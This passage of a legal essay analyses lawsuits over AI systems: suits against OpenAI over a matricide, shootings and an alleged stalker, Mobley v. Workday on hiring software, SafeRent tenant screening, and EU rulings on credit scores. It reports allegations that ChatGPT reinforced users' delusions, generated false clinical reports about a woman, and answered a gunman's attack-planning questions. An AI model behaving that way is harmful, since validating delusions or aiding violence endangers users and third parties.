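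The mother's estate seems to have the more sympathetic case. She was not the one talking to ChatGPT, so OpenAI can't easily blame her for misusing it, and the rule about suicide doesn't apply to her. But her son's crime comes between the chatbot and her death, although in California a crime doesn't automatically break the chain of causation. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find its travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing after him forced a car off the road and killed its driver. The state's Supreme Court upheld a jury verdict against the station because reckless driving was a foreseeable result of the contest. Later courts have read *Weirum* narrowly, as a case about a broadcaster that urged listeners to act at once. The estate would have to argue that ChatGPT did something comparable by confirming a man's fears about his mother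 for months.

### What OpenAI allegedly knew about particular users

Foreseeability is easier to prove if the company had already noticed the user. In April 2026 an anonymous woman sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her. She says it generated false clinical reports, which he sent to her family and colleagues. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports her allegation that OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account in August 2025 under the label "Mass Casualty Weapons". She says a member of the safety team decided the next day that this was a mistake, although the logs named people he was targeting. She also says OpenAI failed to act on an abuse report she sent. OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation.

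She sued a day later, and on 13 April Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the man's chat logs and to keep the account locked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer injunction. This was a temporary restraining order, and it mostly required OpenAI to continue what it was already doing. Even so, few of the families suing over a death had the chance to ask a court to intervene beforehand.

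The suits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 also involve a flagged account. Michigan Public (2026) reported that seven suits accuse OpenAI of failing to report the shooter to the authorities after flagging her account for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Edelson PC, which represents these families too, notes that its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly. In September new plaintiffs alleged that executives responsible for public relations had overruled the safety team's recommendation to report the account. OpenAI disputes this, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). If the plaintiffs can prove the allegation, they will no longer need to argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger.

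### Florida State University and the *Tarasoff* duty

OpenAI is in a stronger position on foreseeability in the litigation over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of them, sued in federal court in May 2026. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that state authorities had disclosed answers ChatGPT gave the gunman about carrying out an attack, and that OpenAI denied any wrongdoing. Joshi argues in her complaint, as quoted by CyberScoop, that the gunman's questions "cumulatively" gave reason for concern that he planned to cause harm, potentially at the university. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that Reese Gourley, a survivor, filed a second suit in August.

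OpenAI has moved to dismiss Joshi's suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known about the gunman's plan and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. There was no known ruling on the motion by early December 2026.

American law generally imposes no duty to warn people about someone else's violence. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist notified the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and two months later he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional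 standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim. The court was ruling on the complaint and did not find that the therapist had been careless.

The duty in *Tarasoff* rested on the special relationship between therapist and patient. OpenAI doesn't diagnose its users or agree to treat them, even if some of them use ChatGPT as a therapist. The patient in *Tarasoff* also stated his intention, whereas Joshi's theory requires OpenAI to infer one from a series of questions. *Tarasoff* also involved one identifiable victim. Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, the same court found no duty to warn after officials released a juvenile offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood. People on a university campus seem closer to the children in that neighbourhood than to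 the victim in *Tarasoff*, although OpenAI could have called the police without knowing who the victims would be.

Another problem for Joshi is that *Tarasoff* is California law. A Florida appeals court declined to follow it in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), partly because psychiatrists can't reliably predict violence. Her better argument is that OpenAI did more than stay silent, because its product allegedly helped the gunman plan. That would bring her case under Florida's general duty not to create foreseeable risks, which Judge Conway applied in *Garcia*. The alleged stalker's case fits *Tarasoff* much more closely, since it arose in California and the woman at risk had reported him herself.

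A general duty to report dangerous users would also lead to many innocent people being reported. With 700 million weekly users, a system that wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 would send the police the names of 7,000 innocent people a week. Courts could avoid most of these false reports by limiting the duty to cases in which a human reviewer had judged the threat credible. But then a company could reduce its risk of liability by having people review fewer accounts.

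### The states' suits

State attorneys general have brought suits that largely avoid the problem of causation. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026), and in September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. Texas has also sued, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

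In the October suits, as Bernard and Hendrix describe them, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. Under consumer protection law, a state can usually seek penalties for misleading claims without proving that the product caused any particular death. The states cite suicides and violence as examples of the danger, so the dispute would mainly be about what OpenAI told the public and what it knew at the time. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa has added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

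None of the state suits had produced a known ruling on the merits by early December 2026. OpenAI could win in one state and lose in another on nearly identical complaints, because each court will apply its own state's statute.

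## Mobley v. Workday: the software vendor as the employer's agent

Unlike the families suing OpenAI, who have chat logs to show a jury, a job applicant rejected by screening software usually has only a rejection email and often can't tell whether anyone read the application. Derek Mobley says he received more than 100 rejections. In February 2023 he sued Workday, which supplied the employers' recruiting software, in a federal court in California. Judge Rita Lin has refused to dismiss his main claims and has provisionally let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim. As of early December 2026, no court was known to have decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

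### One applicant and a hundred employers

Businesses subscribe to Workday's software to collect and process job applications. Someone who clicks on a job advert may land on a Workday page on the employer's website, create an account and upload a résumé. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Mobley alleges that Workday's tools then evaluate the application, sometimes using a personality test, and recommend whether the employer should accept or reject it. He also alleges that the tools learned from biased data and can infer race or age from details such as the applicant's college.

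Mobley is Black and over 40, and his résumé lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He also has anxiety and depression, which he says make applicants likely to do worse on the tests. Since 2017 every employer he applied to through Workday has allegedly rejected him, including Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing much the same job as a contractor. He applied to Unum at 12:55 one morning and received a rejection at 1:50.

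He named none of these employers as defendants. A suit against Unum alone would have rested on a single rejection, which Unum could have explained by pointing to a better candidate. Lin called Workday the "common denominator" of all the rejections, and compared them to one company turning down more than 100 qualified applicants like Mobley. Suing the vendor also means that an order to change the tool would affect every customer that uses it.

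Mobley's rejections alone are weak evidence of discrimination, because the same employers may have turned away most younger and white applicants too. The 1:50 a.m. email suggests that software sent it but doesn't show which rule the software applied, and Unum might have set a minimum requirement that Mobley did not meet. These gaps mattered little in July 2024, when Judge Lin had to decide only whether Mobley's allegations were plausible.

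### How a vendor becomes an agent

On 12 July 2024 Lin granted part of Workday's motion to dismiss and denied the rest. The federal laws Mobley mainly relied on cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency, because an agency finds workers for employers and Mobley had found the adverts himself. But she held that he had plausibly described Workday as the employers' agent. Her argument has five steps:

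1. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.
2. Appeals courts outside the Ninth Circuit have held that an outside firm can itself be liable as an agent if an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform.
3. Deciding whom to reject and whom to interview is one of those functions.
4. Workday's customers allegedly handed part of it to Workday's tools. The company's website advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", and the emails in the middle of the night fit that description.
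5. It makes no difference that software does the work. In a 1982 case, a benefits administrator was liable as an agent for using mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. Lin thought it should not have escaped by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

Under this theory the agent is Workday, not its software. Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program. An employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and discard everyone over 40 is discriminating, but the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program only carries out the employer's rule. Workday's tools allegedly go beyond the employer's rules in recommending who should advance. In *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, which resembles the spreadsheet example, a tutoring company settled for $365,000 in 2023 over allegations that it had programmed its application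 software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over.

Lin also worried that without agency liability, no one would be liable for some discrimination. At the hearing she asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an applicant could sue the employer for intentional discrimination only if the employer knew about the design. On Workday's reading of the law, the vendor would not be liable either.

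That hypothetical is persuasive for intentional discrimination, but Lin dismissed Mobley's intentional discrimination claims in the same order because knowing about unequal effects is not the same as intending them. His surviving claims were for disparate impact, for which an employer can be liable without knowing how its vendor's tool works. The stronger reason to let applicants sue the vendor for disparate impact is that the vendor holds the evidence.

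### Who controls the screening

Workday told the trade publication HR Dive that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes" and that its tools make no hiring decisions. Customers can switch the AI features off or ignore them. In *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), Seyfarth, a law firm that represents employers, criticises Lin's 2025 ruling for using the term "AI recommendation system" without defining it. The criticism is fair, because Lin's distinction between Workday and a spreadsheet depends on how each feature works.

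An employer can have the final say without making the decision in practice. A recruiter who has 2,000 applications and opens only those the tool marks "strong" has formally rejected the rest, but the tool's ratings determined which ones. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang 2026), an essay in the *Stanford Law Review Online*, proposes that a vendor is an agent if recruiters almost never override its recommendations, but not if they treat them as one input among several. Override rates are ambiguous evidence, though, because a recruiter may agree with a low score when the applicant lacks the skills. Knowing whether recruiters open low-scored applications at all would be more informative.

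Chang also answers three legal objections to Lin's theory. The first is based on *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, had supported Mobley, so the objection is that his theory fails without that deference. Chang replies that Lin relied on the statute's words and that "agent", which the statute doesn't define, takes its ordinary common-law meaning. This seems right, since Lin's 2024 order did not defer to the EEOC on the point.

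Workday also argued that the phrase "any agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do. It cited *Miller v. Maxwell's* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit held that individual supervisors are not liable under these statutes. Lin ruled that Workday had raised this argument too late, but she also rejected the argument itself. *Miller* protected individual employees because they have limited resources and their employer can easily discipline them, and she thought neither reason applied to a large vendor.

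The hardest objection is that an agent at common law acts subject to the principal's control, but an employer can't inspect a vendor's proprietary model or watch it score each applicant. According to Chang, a right to control is enough even if the employer rarely uses it, and employers keep that right because they can reconfigure the tool, override its results or cancel the contract.

If Chang is correct, Workday's best factual defence, that its customers are in control, partly undermines this legal one. Evidence of that control makes Workday look more like an agent under the common-law test, although it also suggests that customers delegated very little. The plaintiffs have a similar difficulty. Lin distinguished *Miller* partly because customers allegedly did not control Workday tightly, so the plaintiffs need to show enough control to establish agency, but not so much that the software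 looks like a spreadsheet, which only carries out its user's instructions.

### 1.1 billion rejected applications

On 16 May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claim. People must sign up to join a collective, unlike members of a typical class action for damages. The plaintiffs needed only substantial allegations that they were in a similar position, and the direct effect of certification was to let them notify others of the suit. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". This means that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received the result or the software rejected them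 automatically.

Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone, so nobody fits this definition. Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She thought a "low" score could count as a denied recommendation even if the software can't reject anyone by itself. She left the cut-off for the parties to discuss.

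The 1.1 billion figure often attached to this ruling came from Workday, which was arguing that the collective would be too large to manage. The company was estimating how many *applications* employers rejected through its software in the period, so someone with 200 rejections counts 200 times. The figure also includes applicants under 40 and employers that never switched on the AI features. Chang writes that the order aggregated approximately 1.1 billion applications, but Lin noted that the estimate did not account for the limits in her definition of the collective.

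More than 15,000 people had joined the collective by November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On 10 November, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' separate request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday argues that the three disputed features came from two companies, were trained on different data and work differently for each customer. Two of the features, Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight, rate how well applications match a job. The third, Fetch, finds past applicants for recruiters. Lin added Spotlight and Fetch to the case in July 2025.

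The hearing on the collective is scheduled for 9 March 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). If Workday wins, each member will have to sue alone, and few are likely to, because an expert analysis of the software would cost far more than most could recover. The plaintiffs' lawyers may also be a problem. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in January 2026 Lin said the evidence indicated they had been "asleep at the wheel".

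### A pattern that one employer can't see

A hypothetical example shows why the dispute over group treatment matters. A company advertises a job and receives applications from 20 people under 40 and 20 people aged 40 or over. The tool rates 10 of the younger applicants and 7 of the older ones "good" or "strong", and the recruiter considers only those 17. The selection rate is 50 percent for the younger group and 35 percent for the older group.

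Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The agencies wrote the rule for race, sex and ethnicity, but the arithmetic is the same for age. Here the ratio is 35 to 50, or 70 percent, so the tool fails the test. But the gap is only three people. If the tool had picked 17 of the 40 names at random, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about half the time.

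Suppose the vendor has records from 1,000 employers, covering 20,000 applicants in each age group. The tool rates 10,000 of the younger applicants and 7,000 of the older ones "good" or "strong". The ratio is still 70 percent, but chance no longer plausibly explains it. An individual employer could easily miss the problem. If the true rates were 50 and 35 percent at every employer, about one in five employers with 20 applicants in each group would see the older applicants do at least as well as the younger ones.

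Combining the data can also create a false pattern. Suppose the tool passes 60 percent of everyone who applies for sales jobs and 20 percent of everyone who applies for management jobs, whatever their age. If 15,000 of the younger applicants and 7,500 of the older ones apply for sales jobs, and the rest apply for management jobs, the tool again passes 10,000 younger applicants and 7,000 older ones. An expert for the plaintiffs would therefore have to compare applicants for the same or similar jobs before adding up the differences. This makes Workday's point that the claims span many jobs and employers a serious one, but it calls for a better analysis and doesn't show that a common one is impossible.

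Even if the gap is real, the plaintiffs could still lose. Age discrimination law lets a defendant justify a practice by proving that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity, the standard for race and sex claims. Matching an applicant's skills to the job sounds reasonable, unless, for example, the tool scores applicants higher for recent software courses that have little to do with the work.

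Workday says it tests its products to confirm they do not harm protected groups. The plaintiffs asked for the data from its bias testing, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request on 29 May 2026. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. The ruling may encourage vendors to test, since they can look for bias without creating evidence for the other side. But it also lets a vendor tell the public that its tests are reassuring while keeping the data from applicants who sue.

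### Whether age law protects applicants

In January 2026 Workday argued that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act does not allow disparate impact claims by job applicants. The relevant clause refers to harm to a person's "status as an employee", and the full Seventh and Eleventh Circuit appeals courts have held that it doesn't cover applicants. Workday added that Congress had tried and failed to amend the act to include them.

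Lin rejected this argument on 6 March 2026, again on a motion to dismiss. According to HR Dive (2026), she held that *Loper Bright* did not undermine a 2017 decision by another judge of the same court, which had allowed such claims, because that decision had not depended on deference to the EEOC. She also found the EEOC's longstanding view that the act covers applicants persuasive, and *Loper Bright* still permits courts to consider an agency's view on that basis. Bussing, an employment lawyer, concludes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the order changed little.

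That is true of the next stage of the case, but the issue could still undo the whole age collective. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal it to the Ninth Circuit immediately, because doing so would not bring the litigation closer to an end, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The 15,000 members could therefore win at trial and then lose on appeal if the Ninth Circuit agrees with the other two appeals courts. Mobley's race claim does not face this risk, because the statute on race and sex discrimination expressly mentions applicants.

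### California law for applicants elsewhere

The March order also dismissed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, because the plaintiffs had not tied Workday's conduct to the state, but Lin let them try again. They then alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters, and that the scoring and rejections originated there. On 22 June 2026 she refused to dismiss the revised claims, even for plaintiffs who live elsewhere. (She had indicated this view in a tentative ruling on 27 May and at a hearing on 15 June, so some reports give earlier dates.)

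Workday argued that its liability as an agent should depend on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court ruling that makes an agent directly liable for its own role in activities the act regulates. California regulations from October 2025 go further and define "agent" to include those who perform an employer's traditional functions through an automated system. The plaintiffs' California claims cover age as well as race and sex, so they offer a fallback if the Ninth Circuit rules against applicants under federal age law. But people who joined the federal collective are not automatically part of a California class, and Lin has not yet certified one.

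The June order also let a cancer survivor with asthma continue with a disability claim. She alleges that the tools can infer poor health from medical leave or gaps in employment. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory about Workday's own hiring, because the court had not given permission to add either.

### Private suits without federal support

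Since Mobley sued, the federal government has largely abandoned disparate impact enforcement. The EEOC filed a brief supporting him in April 2024, but in January 2025 it removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that on 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. That December the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal funds.

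None of this repealed the laws Mobley relies on. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the statute on race and sex discrimination, and an executive order can't remove it. Disparate-impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act rest on a 2005 Supreme Court interpretation, which a president can't overrule either. Applicants can still bring their own lawsuits, which judges must decide under the statutes, and states can enforce their own discrimination laws.

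The retreat does make private suits harder to bring. The EEOC can investigate a company and demand its records without charging the worker who complained, whereas a private plaintiff normally has to survive a motion to dismiss before seeing any data. People with one or two suspicious rejections will rarely get that far without a law firm willing to pay for years of litigation. The retreat could also weaken the March 2026 ruling, because courts give more weight to an agency's view when it has stayed consistent. If the EEOC announced that age discrimination law does not protect applicants, Lin's ruling would lose one of its supports but would still have the 2017 decision behind it.

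Some plaintiffs have avoided disparate impact claims altogether. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026 by lawyers including a former EEOC chair, applicants accuse a vendor of secretly compiling reports on them. They rely on federal and California consumer reporting laws, which do not require proof of an unequal effect on any group.

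## SafeRent and SCHUFA: liability for scores that others act on

Landlords and lenders often rely on scores that another company calculates. When a rejected applicant takes legal action against that company, it usually argues, as Workday does, that its customers make the decisions. In July 2023 a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss a discrimination suit against SafeRent, a tenant-screening company that later settled. That December the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA can itself be an automated decision. But in February 2026 a US appeals court ruled for SafeRent over a different product, because the landlord had set the criteria and made the decision.

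### A score that left out the rent subsidy

Mary Louis, a 54-year-old Black woman, had a housing voucher, a public subsidy for low-income tenants. The local housing agency would pay about 69 percent of her rent directly to the landlord. Metropolitan Management Group turned her down for an apartment because her SafeRent Score was too low. She offered references from landlords and employers, but Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening. She had to take an apartment that cost $200 more a month, in an area with more crime. These are her allegations, as described in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023).

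SafeRent's score runs from 200 to 800 and combines credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payment performance and evictions. Each landlord picks a minimum score, and SafeRent then tells the landlord to accept, decline or accept with conditions. Landlords allegedly set that minimum without knowing how the formula weighted each factor, and could not change the formula.

The formula also did not account for vouchers. On a $2,000 apartment, the agency would have paid $1,380 of Louis's rent and she would have owed $620. A score calculated as if she owed the full $2,000 overstates the landlord's risk, though a landlord might still reasonably want to know whether she would pay the $620 or had been evicted before. According to her lawyers at Cohen Milstein, housing agencies pay on average more than 73 percent of a voucher holder's rent, so Louis's share was not unusually small.

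Massachusetts law forbids landlords from discriminating against people for receiving housing subsidies, but the federal Fair Housing Act does not, so the federal claim had to be about race and national origin. In their complaint, the plaintiffs cited median credit scores of 725 for white consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 612 for Black consumers, and argued that a score based largely on credit history would lead landlords to reject Black and Hispanic applicants more often.

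### Why the suit against SafeRent could continue

SafeRent argued that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to it because it was not a landlord and had no authority to make housing decisions. Judge Angel Kelley rejected this argument on 26 July 2023. The act makes it unlawful to refuse to rent or "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Supreme Court has held that the quoted phrase refers to the consequences of an action, and Kelley found nothing in it that limits liability to whoever makes the final decision.

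Kelley added that, if the allegations were true, SafeRent made the decision in practice, because it alone controlled the calculation, it advertised the score as a way to "automate human judgment", and Metropolitan had told Louis that it could not override the result. She did not need the agency theory that Judge Lin later used against Workday, because this part of the act describes forbidden conduct without listing who can be liable for it. The Massachusetts statute does list who can be liable, but it also forbids aiding and abetting discrimination, and that was enough to keep SafeRent in the case.

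SafeRent next objected that the complaint contained no figures on who got apartments. Kelley allowed the plaintiffs to infer the effect from the gap in credit scores. That inference is reasonable on a motion to dismiss but would have been weak at trial. The median scores describe all American consumers, but the plaintiffs were suing on behalf of voucher holders, who all have low incomes. The gap between Black and white voucher holders could be much smaller than the 113 points between the national medians. The claim under Massachusetts law did not have this problem, because it compared voucher holders with everyone else.

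SafeRent also said that something other than credit history might explain any gap. Kelley answered that nearly all the other factors were financial too. Because SafeRent kept the weights secret, she refused to fault the plaintiffs for being unable to say how much each factor counted. She accepted that SafeRent had not created the inequalities behind the credit scores, but said it had chosen to rely on those scores.

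The judge did dismiss the claims under the state's consumer protection law, because the plaintiffs had alleged no conduct bad enough to count as unfair. The parties settled before any court decided whether the score discriminated.

### What SafeRent paid and what it changed

SafeRent agreed to a $2.275 million settlement, announced in April 2024 (Cohen Milstein, 2024), and Judge Kelley approved it that November. The *Final Approval Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024) covers voucher holders who lost housing in Massachusetts because of their score, with a separate class for those who are Black or Hispanic. Under the order, nobody may use the settlement as evidence that SafeRent did anything wrong.

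SafeRent's product changes apply nationwide, according to The Verge's *AI Landlord Screening Tool Will Stop Scoring Low-Income Tenants After Discrimination Suit* (2024). For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords scores for voucher holders or recommendations based on those scores. Landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). A third party acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate any new score before SafeRent uses it, according to Fortune (2024). Kelley's court can enforce the settlement for five years after SafeRent confirms that it has made the changes.

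The settlement made a real but narrow change. SafeRent had to stop scoring voucher holders, but it did not have to add a voucher's value to its formula. It can still score everyone else, so a Black applicant without a voucher gets nothing from the settlement, although the gap in credit scores affects her too. A landlord can still read a voucher holder's credit report and reject her over an old debt, but she has a better chance of persuading someone to look at her case. Monica Douglas, the other named plaintiff, got her apartment when a housing group helped her appeal.

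### The same company's criminal records filter

Under its former name, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, SafeRent defended a suit over CrimSAFE, a program that searches for applicants' criminal records. On 20 July 2023, six days before Kelley's ruling, a federal judge in Connecticut found for the company on the housing claims after a ten-day trial without a jury. The appeal lasted until February 2026. *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, gives the facts.

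Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to live with her after an accident left him with a brain injury. In April 2016 her building's manager, WinnResidential, rejected him because CrimSAFE had reported "Record(s) Found". Arroyo did not learn until December that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. The charge was no longer pending by April 2017, and Mikhail moved in that June, 14 months after the rejection.

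WinnResidential had chosen which types of offence CrimSAFE should look for, how serious they must be and how far back to search. Landlords can choose to go back up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. The report on Mikhail included instructions for the company to check that the records applied to him and to follow its own policies. But WinnResidential had set CrimSAFE to hide the details from its on-site staff, because executives feared that leasing commissions would influence the staff's decisions. The leasing agent saw only that there was a record, and told Arroyo that the application had failed.

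The trial judge concluded that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic because the company did not make housing unavailable. The Second Circuit, which covers Connecticut, New York and Vermont, affirmed the result for a different reason. It agreed with Kelley that the act excludes no type of defendant, but found that Arroyo had not proved that CoreLogic's conduct was connected closely enough to the rejection to be its proximate cause.

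The Supreme Court held in 2017 that foreseeable harm is not enough for liability under this act. The Second Circuit reads that decision as generally limiting liability to harm at the first step after the defendant's conduct. After CoreLogic supplied the program, WinnResidential chose the settings, decided what to do with the result and rejected Mikhail, so the harm came too many steps later for CoreLogic to be liable.

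Arroyo also relied on the "cat's paw" theory, under which an employer can be liable for firing someone based on a biased supervisor's report, even if the manager who made the decision was not biased. The judges rejected this argument because the theory applies only when the person deciding is a "mere conduit" for someone else, and WinnResidential had applied its own policies. One fact in the opinion supports Arroyo's argument. When Arroyo complained, WinnResidential said it did not know the facts behind its criminal background findings because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. But a landlord can trust a report to be accurate and still make the decision itself.

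The Second Circuit also reversed the trial judge's $4,000 award to Mikhail under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which entitles people to see the file a screening company holds on them. CoreLogic had told Arroyo for months that she needed a power of attorney, which her son was not capable of signing. The court reversed the award because she never sent a valid copy of the court document that made her his conservator, even after CoreLogic explained what was wrong with the one she had sent.

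The judges also held that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, a non-profit that had sued alongside her, lacked standing. They applied a 2024 Supreme Court decision that an organisation cannot gain standing by spending money to oppose a defendant. A year before that decision, Kelley had let a Massachusetts non-profit sue SafeRent. That group might still have standing, because it helps clients find apartments and low scores made that work harder. But other advocacy groups will find it harder to bring these cases, even though they are often better placed than a single applicant to notice a pattern.

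### Whose criteria the product applies

The two American rulings are easier to reconcile than their results suggest, because CrimSAFE applied the landlord's criteria while the SafeRent Score applied SafeRent's own. A landlord that asks CrimSAFE for every pending charge knows what it will get, whereas Metropolitan knew only that Louis's score was below its minimum. Judge Lin made much the same distinction between Workday and the maker of a spreadsheet.

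On this reading, SafeRent could still be liable for its score in New York or Connecticut. But the Second Circuit's first-step rule may protect it there too, because a landlord always acts after receiving the score. SafeRent could have argued that Metropolitan set the minimum and chose not to hear appeals, and that those choices kept Louis from getting the apartment. Her best reply would have been that Metropolitan exercised no judgment about her and was therefore a conduit.

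The Second Circuit's ruling does not bind courts in Massachusetts, and no further ruling in the Connecticut case was known by early December 2026. The Second Circuit's decision gives screening companies a reason to offer landlords more settings and to remind them in every report to use their own judgment. A court that followed the decision would need to ask whether landlords actually use their own judgment. In Arroyo's case, the leasing agent did not follow the reminder.

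### When a score is a decision in EU law

The European case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency told OQ her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It said its customers made the actual decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority in the German state of Hesse, lost, and appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

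Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies if three conditions are met, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) found that SCHUFA's score could meet all of them:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word. The judges read it broadly enough to include a calculation of how likely someone is to repay a loan.
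2. **It must rest solely on automated processing.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
3. **It must have legal effects or affect the person similarly significantly.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

The court's key step was to treat the score separately from the loan decision. A bank employee may sign the refusal, but no person at SCHUFA decides the score. Article 22 therefore still covers the score if the bank "draws strongly" on it, even when an employee makes the final loan decision.

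Calling a prediction a decision is a little odd, since a forecast of rain does not cancel a football match, even if the organisers always follow it. The judges' practical argument is more convincing. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Louis had the same problem with Metropolitan.

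Once a score counts as a decision, Article 22 prohibits it unless it is necessary for a contract between the person and the company responsible for the decision, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The person must also be able to give their view, contest the result and have a human intervene.

The ruling did not make SCHUFA's scoring illegal. The Court of Justice gave an interpretation that binds courts throughout the EU, and it left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German statute on credit scoring satisfied the second exception. The Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that it did.

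The ruling also leaves open how strongly a lender must rely on a score. Almost automatic refusal is enough, but it is unclear what happens if a low score leads to refusal in 60 percent of cases, or if the lender combines scores from three agencies. An agency may not know how each customer uses its scores, even though its own duties depend on that use. Metropolitan's alleged practice would be an easy case, since Metropolitan told Louis that it could not override the score. The European test depends on how much the customer relies on the score, whereas the Second Circuit put most weight on the customer's power to decide for itself.

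### An explanation despite trade secrets

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. The information it sent even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

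An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough, but the parties kept arguing over what else Dun & Bradstreet had to tell CK. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who said she needed the data used, the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. The expert said the company should also give her a list of the scores it had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The company said its method was a trade secret.

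The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) confirmed that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not follow either. The judges suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet might say, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of three months.

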